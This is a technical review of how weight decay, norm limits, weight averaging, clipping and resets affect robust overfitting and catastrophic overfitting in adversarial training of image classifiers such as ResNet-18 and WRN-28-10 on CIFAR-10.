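Practitioners combine weight decay with adversarial training, as Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) proposed in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*. They also judged weight decay apparently superior to adversarial training, because it stayed stable over a broader range of conditions and reduced every kind of generalisation error they considered. Later results on CIFAR-10 do not support using weight decay as a replacement. In *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks via Weight Scale Shifting*, Liu, Cui and Chan (2020) trained WRN-28-10 with weight decay in both ordinary and adversarial training. Under a 10-step attack with a budget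 of 0.03, robust accuracy was 2.03% after ordinary training and 41.01% after adversarial training.

### Early stopping, schedules and averaging

Robust test accuracy typically peaks soon after the first drop in the learning rate and then declines, while the network fits the attacked training images more and more closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, call this robust overfitting. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6% by the end of training. The robust accuracy of Wei and colleagues' network also peaked early, at epoch 108 of 200.

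Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with penalties on the weights, using PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. They tried several penalty strengths and report the best. For early stopping, they chose the weights using 1,000 validation images, and training already included the standard weight decay. For the penalties, the best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the penalties' results. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies in per cent.

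| Method | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Clean, end of training | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation images | 81.8 | 53.1 | – | – |
| ℓ1 penalty | 84.6 | 51.4 | 84.1 | 47.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty (weight decay) | 85.1 | 53.6 | 84.3 | 44.8 |

The last figure is uncertain because Rice and colleagues give the final robust error of the ℓ2 run as 55.2% in the text and one table, but as 51.4% in another. This report's table uses 55.2% because it fits the 8.8-point decline they report. With either value, training to the end with an ℓ2 penalty was worse than stopping early.

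Combining a stronger ℓ2 penalty with early stopping raised robust accuracy by at most half a point, but raised clean accuracy by about three points. Even stronger penalties eliminated the overfitting, but only by making the network fit the training data poorly. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised weight decay in VGG networks.

The learning-rate schedule affects robustness about as much as weight decay does. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, a stepwise schedule reached a robust accuracy of 50.80%, compared with 47.49% for a cosine schedule and 47.73% for an exponential one. Their clean accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other. However, the cosine schedule did slightly better than the stepwise one for a larger network with extra data and averaged weights.

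Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, w̄, and updates it after every training step:

w̄ ← τ·w̄ + (1 − τ)·w

The averaged copy makes the predictions at test time. With τ = 0.9975, it raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 52.31% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. It also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. Averaging smooths the path of the weights but does not limit how far they can move.

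### Batch normalisation and the effective learning rate

In most of these networks, the length of many weight vectors has no effect on what the network computes. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a channel's signal over the mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying the weights w that feed the channel by a positive number c multiplies the signal, its mean and its standard deviation by c, and the factor cancels. The training loss therefore satisfies L(cw) = L(w), apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

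∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

so larger weights have smaller gradients. A gradient step from cw with learning rate η ends at

cw − (η/c)·∇L(w) = c·[w − (η/c²)·∇L(w)]

With these weights, the network computes the same function as one that took a step from w with learning rate η/c². Halving the weights therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged but quadruples the effective learning rate of the next step.

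Projection onto an origin-centred Euclidean ball multiplies scale-invariant weights by a number below 1, so its only effect is to raise the effective learning rate. If the weights stay on the boundary of a ball of radius B, the effective rate is proportional to η/B². Halving the radius then has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate η, so tuning both is redundant.

Weight decay works in a similar way here. Because rescaling w does not change the loss, the gradient g is perpendicular to w, and a plain gradient step always lengthens the weights:

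‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Decay of strength λ shortens the squared length by about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step. This balances the growth from gradient steps when each one moves the weights by a fraction √(2ηλ) of their length. With η = 0.1, this fraction is 1% for a decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.45% for 1 × 10⁻⁴, though momentum changes the exact figures. Weak decay therefore acts partly like a lower learning rate. That may be why Pang and colleagues' networks with weak decay learned faster at first and overfitted sooner, since robust overfitting also tends to start when the learning rate drops.

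This argument does not apply to several parts of a network. Nothing normalises the final layer's class scores, so its weights directly set the size of the margins. The argument also does not apply to biases or to batch normalisation's scale and shift parameters. Rice and colleagues recommend leaving these out of a weight penalty, which lets the scale parameters grow freely. In Liang and Huang's experiments, growth in those layers offset limits on the convolutions.

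The wide residual networks and PreActResNet-18 contain a less obvious exception. Each of their blocks has two convolutions and a skip connection that carries the block's input past them. Normalisation directly follows the first convolution, but the second convolution's output is added to the skip connection before any normalisation. Rescaling the second convolution alone therefore changes its share of the sum, and with it the function the network computes. About half the convolutions in these networks are of this second kind, so an origin-centred limit on their weights can do more than alter the learning rate.

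The argument also applies only to limits that rescale the weights. Capping a matrix's largest singular values changes their ratio to the smaller ones, and normalisation does not undo that change. Keeping the weights within a ball around their initial values limits their direction as well as their length. For example, a weight vector that starts with length 10 and may move by at most 1 can turn at most about six degrees from its initial direction, even if it is later normalised.

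### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed decay strength can be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjust it at every step:

λ_t = κ·‖∇L(w_t)‖ / ‖w_t‖

The trainer chooses the constant κ. The rule keeps the length of the decay term at a fixed fraction κ of the gradient's length. The program also averages λ_t over recent steps, and the extra computation is negligible.

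They tuned both kinds of decay separately on six datasets, trying up to twice as many values for the fixed kind. The table shows percentage accuracies and the Euclidean norm of the trained weights for four of these datasets. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Dataset | Decay | Weight norm | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 35.58 | 84.31 | 45.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 7.11 | 87.08 | 50.03 |
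| CIFAR-100 | Fixed | 51.32 | 60.15 | 22.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive | 13.41 | 61.39 | 27.15 |
| SVHN | Fixed | 102.11 | 92.04 | 44.16 |
| SVHN | Adaptive | 5.39 | 93.04 | 47.10 |
| Flowers | Fixed | 19.94 | 90.98 | 32.35 |
| Flowers | Adaptive | 13.87 | 90.39 | 39.22 |

Adaptive decay improved robust accuracy on all six datasets and clean accuracy on five. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights may contribute to these gains. But in a network with batch normalisation, smaller weights also mean larger effective steps. The fivefold reduction in norm on CIFAR-10 would by itself multiply the effective learning rate by 25 in the scale-invariant layers. In the balance calculation above, the step relative to the length of the weights is 2κ, which does not depend on η. This agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that their method is less sensitive to the learning rate, and suggests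 that better control of the step size explains some of the gain.

Their fixed-decay baseline also looks weak. They trained WRN-28-10 with a cosine schedule and a 7-step attack, and the best fixed decay reached 45.19% robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% with the same architecture and a fixed decay, but with a stepwise schedule and a 10-step attack. That is slightly above the adaptive result, so the adaptive rule may mainly compensate for a schedule that works poorly with fixed decay.

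### Shifting scale between ReLU layers

Networks without normalisation have a related problem. Because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive a, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a and dividing the next layer's weights by a leaves the output unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that training can therefore reduce the weight-decay penalty without making the network any simpler.

Suppose two layers have norms of 8 and 2, so their squared norms add up to 68. Halving the first layer and doubling the second gives both a norm of 4 and reduces the sum to 32, without changing the function or the product of the norms, 16. Liu and colleagues show that, under such rescaling, the sum is always smallest when every layer has the same norm. In a 20-layer network, doubling one layer's norm doubles the product but raises the smallest penalty that rebalancing can reach by only about 7%.

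A hard limit on the norm of all the weights together has the same loophole. Two layers with norms 8 and 2 lie outside a ball of radius 6, while the equivalent layers with norms 4 and 4 lie inside it. Separate limits for each layer do cap the product of the norms, since if each norm is at most 4, the product is at most 16. But projection would shorten the norms from 8 and 2 to 4 and 2, halving the output, even though the equivalent network with norms 4 and 4 also satisfies the limits.

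Liu and colleagues instead penalise the product itself and add a term that encourages each layer to rely on few weights. They compared this penalty with weight decay and with Parseval training, which keeps each weight matrix close to orthogonal and therefore keeps its spectral norm close to 1. The table shows the percentage accuracy of WRN-28-10 after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01.

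| Control on the weights | Clean | Robust, budget 0.01 | Robust, budget 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 89.44 | 72.56 | 41.01 |
| Product penalty | 89.90 | 73.51 | 44.15 |
| Parseval, orthogonality only | 89.39 | 73.13 | 36.84 |
| Parseval, full method | 83.82 | 64.44 | 29.43 |

The product penalty beat weight decay on all three measures, by up to three points. The full Parseval method, which also restricts how residual blocks combine their signals, did much worse. Orthogonality alone did slightly better than weight decay at the training budget but four points worse at the larger one. So, at least in a wide residual network, not every way of controlling spectral norms produces the gains that Farnia and colleagues got from a spectral limit.

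### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, introduced the temporary weight perturbation that Yu and colleagues later refined. Their method trains the network to withstand the most harmful perturbation v within a limit:

min over w of [ max over v of ρ(w + v) ], with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

Here ρ is the adversarial loss and γ a small fraction. A training step first attacks the inputs as usual. It then updates the weight perturbation v, layer by layer, with the attacked inputs held fixed:

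v ← Π_γ( v + η₂·‖w‖·∇L(w + v)/‖∇L(w + v)‖ )

The projection Π_γ shortens any layer's perturbation that exceeds its limit. Finally, the program takes a gradient step from w + v and subtracts v again, so the net change to the learned weights is

w ← w − η₃·∇L(w + v)

No projection acts on w. If a layer has norm 20 and γ is 0.005, its perturbation can have a norm of up to 0.1. If training doubles the layer's norm, the limit on the perturbation doubles too, and nothing discourages the growth.

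Wu and colleagues chose a relative limit for two reasons. Typical weight sizes differ between layers, so they considered a single fixed limit impossible, and ReLU networks allow the scale shifting described above. With a relative limit, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 does not change the effect of the permitted perturbations.

The method flattens the loss around the learned weights. Wu and colleagues found that the loss became sharper as the robust generalisation gap widened during ordinary adversarial training, and that methods with smaller gaps had flatter losses. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation raised PreActResNet-18's best robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 52.79% to 55.39%, and its robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty, by contrast, did not beat early stopping in their tests.

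For WRN-34-10, the perturbation raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.07% to 85.57%. Combined with TRADES, it raised robust accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17% and clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.36%. It added about 8% to training time.

The size of the weight perturbation, γ, still needs tuning. Values between 0.001 and 0.005 worked well for both standard adversarial training and TRADES. At 0.02, the loss was flattest and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

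### Why practitioners leave projection out

The stated reasons for not projecting the weights come mostly from theorists. Gao and colleagues used projection to complete their proof and conjectured that deep networks do not need it in practice. Zhang and colleagues called it artificial and removed it. In the practical work, Gowal and colleagues give no reason for leaving the weights unprojected. Wu and colleagues come closest to giving a practical reason when they object to fixed limits, but their objection concerns the temporary perturbation.

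The remaining reasons are inferences from the experiments. Softer controls already deal with much of the problem a norm limit would address. Early stopping recovers most of the robustness lost to overfitting, and weight perturbation improves robustness further. In networks with batch normalisation, an origin-centred limit partly duplicates the effect of the learning rate. Researchers who start from shared code also inherit its weight decay, but would have to add projection themselves.

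A radius may also be harder to choose than a decay strength. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, any decay within a tenfold range worked about equally well. In Wang and colleagues' projected runs on MNIST, robust accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the radius shrank past a threshold. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a ball around the initial weights can exclude every robust network, which moderate weight decay does not do because it excludes no networks.

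Computing time is unlikely to be the reason standard adversarial training omits weight projection, since even Farnia and colleagues' spectral limit added little to training time. The omission also does not show that projection would do harm, because there is still no direct comparison on CIFAR-10.

A constraint still makes sense when training requires a guarantee that a penalty can't give, such as a certified Lipschitz bound. That bound requires a limit on every layer, including any batch normalisation layers. In networks without batch normalisation, a per-layer spectral limit is worth testing against weight decay, which it beat in Farnia and colleagues' comparison. For fine-tuning, the results of Gouk and colleagues and of Loo and colleagues support a ball around the pre-trained weights more strongly than one around random weights. A hard limit also suits experiments like those of Wang and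 colleagues, which test how far the weights must move for the network to become robust.

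## Weight limits and sudden loss of robustness in single-step adversarial training

In multi-step adversarial training, robustness declines gradually after its peak, and practitioners limit the decline with weight decay, early stopping and averaging. Single-step training takes much less computation but can lose nearly all its robustness within one epoch. Two studies from 2026 trace this failure to changes in the weights. One compares weight clipping, a form of projection, with two penalties, and the other moves the weights back to their running average when robustness drops.

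### Single-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

A single-step attack moves every input coordinate by the full budget ε, in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

Single-step adversarial training needs one extra gradient computation per weight update, so an epoch takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, compared several versions of the method on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracies, with robust accuracy measured under a 50-step attack.

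| Training attack | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 8 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the single-step attack from training, but multi-step attacks defeat it completely.

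Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a single step finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear in the input across the allowed set. If the loss is curved, it may peak halfway to the boundary and be low again where the single step lands, at the boundary. Training then never includes the peak, but a multi-step attack can find it.

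In one run, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under the training attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the loss was no longer close to linear. A random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, but training with one still collapsed at a budget of 10/255.

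### Early evidence from the weights

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter became an edge detector that amplified small noise, and its weights grew much larger than the others'. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable filter in deep networks.

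In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined an 18-layer residual network trained with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The largest singular values in its early layers nearly tripled as its robustness collapsed. Removing the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers lowered accuracy under the single-step attack by 22 percentage points, but raised accuracy under a multi-step attack only to 2.65%. The large weights therefore seem to support the network's false robustness to single-step attacks, but removing them restores little real robustness.

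Limiting such weights from the start works better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, penalised the first convolutional layer's response to the training perturbation. With perturbations of up to 8/255, single-step training then reached 81.7% accuracy on clean images and 42.8% under AutoAttack. Without the penalty, robustness collapsed to zero despite the usual weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The penalty targets the patterns the attack produces, so its success doesn't show that limiting the layer's whole norm would work.

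### Clipping as projection onto a box

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that someone plants in a network by training it on images with a secret trigger. In this account, the network learns to use patterns in the training perturbations as a shortcut to the label. The researchers found that collapsed networks contained outlier weights, which lie far from their layer's mean absolute weight. They suspect that these outliers form the shortcut, and tested suppressing them with an ℓ2 penalty, clipping, and a penalty aimed at outliers.

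Clipping replaces any weight above a limit c with c, and any weight below −c with −c. This is exact Euclidean projection onto the box of weights whose entries all lie between −c and c. The projection has to minimise

Σᵢ (vᵢ − ŵᵢ)², with every |vᵢ| ≤ c

where ŵ holds the weights after the update. Each term involves only one weight, so the program can minimise the terms separately. If ŵᵢ is already within the limits, the best choice is vᵢ = ŵᵢ, and otherwise it is the nearer limit. Wong and colleagues note the same equivalence for input perturbations.

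The box is an origin-centred ball of radius c in the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value among a vector's entries. With c = 2, clipping turns (0.5, −3, 1) into (0.5, −2, 1). Projection onto a Euclidean ball of radius 2 would instead shrink all three weights by the same factor, to about (0.31, −1.87, 0.62). Clipping therefore changes the direction of the weight vector, which batch normalisation does not undo.

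Zhao and colleagues clip each layer's weights at a multiple of their mean absolute value, apparently ten. If every weight in a layer doubles, the limit doubles too, so clipping restricts how unequal the weights are but not how large they can become.

Clipping also changes the limit, because the limit depends on the mean. Suppose a layer has 99 weights of 0.01 and one of 0.5. The mean is 0.0149, so clipping at ten times the mean reduces the largest weight to 0.149. That lowers the mean to about 0.0114 and the limit to about 0.114, so the clipped weight is too large again. Guarantees for projection onto a fixed convex set do not cover this procedure because the limit changes.

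### The outlier penalty and its results

Zhao and colleagues' own method adds a penalty for every weight w in the convolutional layers:

exp( |w − w̄|/(w̄ + α) − η ) · |w − w̄|

Here w̄ is the layer's mean absolute weight, η is 10, and α is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a layer with w̄ = 0.01, a weight of 0.03 adds less than 0.00001 to the loss, while a weight of 0.16 adds about 22. The penalty is therefore always present but has almost no effect on ordinary weights.

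In three runs of each method, the ℓ2 penalty did not prevent the collapse late in training. Clipping helped, but training remained unstable and could collapse again at any point. Robustness was also slightly lower with clipping. With the outlier penalty, training stayed stable in all three runs.

Batch normalisation may explain why the ℓ2 penalty failed. In a standard ResNet-18, batch normalisation directly follows every convolution, so when an ℓ2 penalty shrinks the weights uniformly, it changes neither the network's function nor the relative size of the outliers. The outlier penalty may do better than clipping because it starts to push a weight back before the weight reaches the clipping limit.

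The table shows percentage accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained and tested with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual size. Robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest accuracy under a ten-step attack.

| Start of the single-step attack | Outlier penalty | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Clean, end | Robust, end | Stable runs |
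|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 54.69 | 12.63 | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Random | Yes | 74.33 | 15.72 | 74.84 | 15.70 | 3 of 3 |
| Earlier perturbations | No | 59.01 | 12.39 | 82.37 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Earlier perturbations | Yes | 65.26 | 22.47 | 65.33 | 22.21 | 3 of 3 |

With a random start, the penalised network has about 20 points more clean accuracy and three points more robust accuracy than the unpenalised network's best checkpoint. That checkpoint is a fairer comparison than the end of training, when the unpenalised network has six points more clean accuracy than the penalised one but no robustness left.

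The network's robustness depends more on the training attack than on the penalty. Starting each attack from perturbations of earlier epochs, combined with a penalty on changes in the network's predictions, raised final robust accuracy from 15.70% to 22.21%. Lin and colleagues reached 21.98% at the same budget with ten-step training, although on a slightly different network.

The problem can also be solved without controlling the weights. An earlier method, which keeps a network's predictions on clean and attacked images close together, reached robust accuracy within 0.2 points of the outlier penalty's with either kind of start.

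In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks on images that contained a fixed perturbation for each class, a form of data poisoning that stops networks from learning the real features. With the outlier penalty, clean accuracy was 86.48% when the perturbations had size 6/255, but only 46.57% at 8/255. The drop suggests that networks can learn shortcuts without outlying weights, which Zhao and colleagues explain by saying that a strong perturbation can become linked to a label without them.

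### Following the weights through a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in much finer detail by saving the weights and their running average every 100 mini-batches. Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the plain single-step attack and a budget of 8/255, and robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

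Between two consecutive checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while robust accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%. The running average of the weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Each step gives the newest weights a share of 0.0005 in the average, so 100 steps replace about 5% of it.

As the network lost its robustness to a ten-step attack, its accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86%. Anyone testing a weight limit with an attack this weak could mistake a collapsed network for a very robust one.

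Pan then measured what lies between the running average w̄ and the current weights w, by evaluating networks along the straight line

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄), for α from 0 to 1

and recomputing the training attack at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along this line. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end.

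The 7.5% figure may understate how much the loss changes. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) describes the training protocol, which uses label smoothing of 0.4, giving some of the target probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes, the usual form of smoothing keeps the loss above about 1.44, and random guessing gives 2.30. If Pan's measurements include the smoothing, a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those two values. The drop in robustness is still much larger.

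### Why training does not reverse the drift

A gradient step with learning rate η moves the weights along a unit direction v by −η∇L·v, where ∇L·v is the slope of the training loss in that direction. If the slope is 0.001 and η is 0.1, the step moves the weights back by only 0.0001. So when the loss is nearly flat along the path to the collapsed weights, gradient descent barely moves the weights back.

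Multi-step training differs from single-step training because its loss includes the attacks that succeed after robustness collapses. If the weights moved in the same way, that loss would rise sharply and gradient descent would push them back towards the robust weights. Weight decay acts regardless of the loss, but it only pulls the weights towards the origin, which does not turn them towards the robust weights.

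The flat loss explains only why the weights do not return after they drift away. Pan argues informally that gradient noise causes the drift, and that averaging cancels much of this noise. However, Pan also says that drift in plain single-step training has a persistent bias, which averaging cannot cancel. The flat path was measured in plain single-step training, so noise is unlikely to be the whole cause there.

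The measurements also do not show that a limit could target just a few weights. In one collapsed network, eight large weight arrays in the later layers accounted for 58% of the squared movement. But when Pan restored the arrays that had moved most to their earlier values, robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Lin and colleagues instead found the greatest damage in early layers. The two results are hard to compare because Lin and colleagues used singular values and sensitivity tests, while total movement is naturally larger in later layers, which have more weights. A convolution in the last stage of ResNet-18 can have 64 times as many weights as one in the first.

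### Resets and continuous pulls

Pan replaces the weights with their running average when robustness drops. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the program resets the weights to this average. It does so at most five times, with resets at least three epochs apart.

Pan applied this to a stronger single-step method, which trains on clean images and penalises differences between the class scores for the clean and attacked versions of each image. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

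| Intervention | Robust accuracy (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.67 on average in two runs, about 7.5 in the other two | 4 |
| Reset after a drop of more than 8 points | 50.45 on average | 4 |
| Reset after a drop of more than 10 points | 7.94 | 1 |
| One reset at epoch 18, whatever the robustness | 49.99 | 1 |
| Continuous pull, strength 0.02 | 50.1 to 50.5 in four runs, 7.14 in one | 5 |
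| Continuous pull, strength 0.05 | 8.15 | 1 |

Without resets, the average over four runs is 29.1%, but no run finished near that value. The gain from 29.1% to 50.45% also overstates the effect of the resets, because they occurred in only one of the four runs. Another random seed collapsed without the reset rule and survived with it, even though the rule never triggered in that run. This may be because, as Pan notes, adding measurement code changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse.

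The best evidence comes from one seed trained with two thresholds. Both runs were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of eight points, the program reset the weights at the first abnormal epoch and the network finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of ten, the reset came an epoch later and the network finished at 7.94%. By that later reset, the average included another epoch of updates, which made up about 17% of it. The single reset at epoch 18 also rescued this seed, although Pan had to know in advance when the seed would collapse. Returning to the average therefore matters more than how the program detects the drop.

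The continuous version pulls the weights towards their average every eight steps:

w ← w − s·max(0, D − D₀)·(w − w̄)

Here, s is the strength, and D measures how much the network's predictions on attacked images differ from those of the averaged network. Nothing happens while D is below the threshold D₀. At s = 0.02, one run failed because it degraded slowly and D never crossed D₀.

Pan concludes that a pull of strength 0.05 destroys training because it also reverses useful learning. This is plausible, but it rests on one run of a method that collapses about half the time without intervention. The run's result of 8.15% is close to that of the collapsed runs without intervention, so the pull may have failed to prevent a collapse rather than caused one.

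Neither the continuous pull nor the resets fixed plain single-step training. The pull ended at 0.00% and the resets at 38.34%, about one point above the 37.28% that Pan and Yao report for plain single-step training with weight averaging and checkpoint selection. Pan attributes the failure to the average itself drifting away from the robust weights. When the number of resets was not limited, the program made 68 in 100 epochs.

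The experiments include only four runs each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset rule never triggered in the main runs on the two harder datasets, so the good results there come from the underlying training method. The rule can also miss a collapse. In one run without resets, robust accuracy stayed near 59% on the validation images but fell to about 26% on the test images.

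### Resets compared with norm balls

A reset returns the weights to the average when validation robustness drops. Until then, they can move any distance. Weight projection depends only on distance, and it moves weights outside the norm ball back to its boundary.

This difference matters because the collapse is so quick. A ball around the initial weights would have to include the weights reached over about 19 epochs of useful training, or some 7,000 steps, but exclude those reached only about 100 steps later. No single radius can do both unless those 100 steps cover an unusually large distance.

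Pan's results therefore suggest caution about constant constraints that oppose all movement equally, but they do not rule out every constant constraint. Zhao and colleagues' outlier penalty was active throughout training and stayed stable in all three runs. It had little effect on ordinary weights, so the network could keep learning. Pan's controls do not include a hard ball around the running average, which would be the closest equivalent to Pan's continuous pull. Its radius would be hard to choose for the same reason as the strength of the pull, because too loose a limit could fail to stop a slow collapse and too tight a limit could block useful learning.
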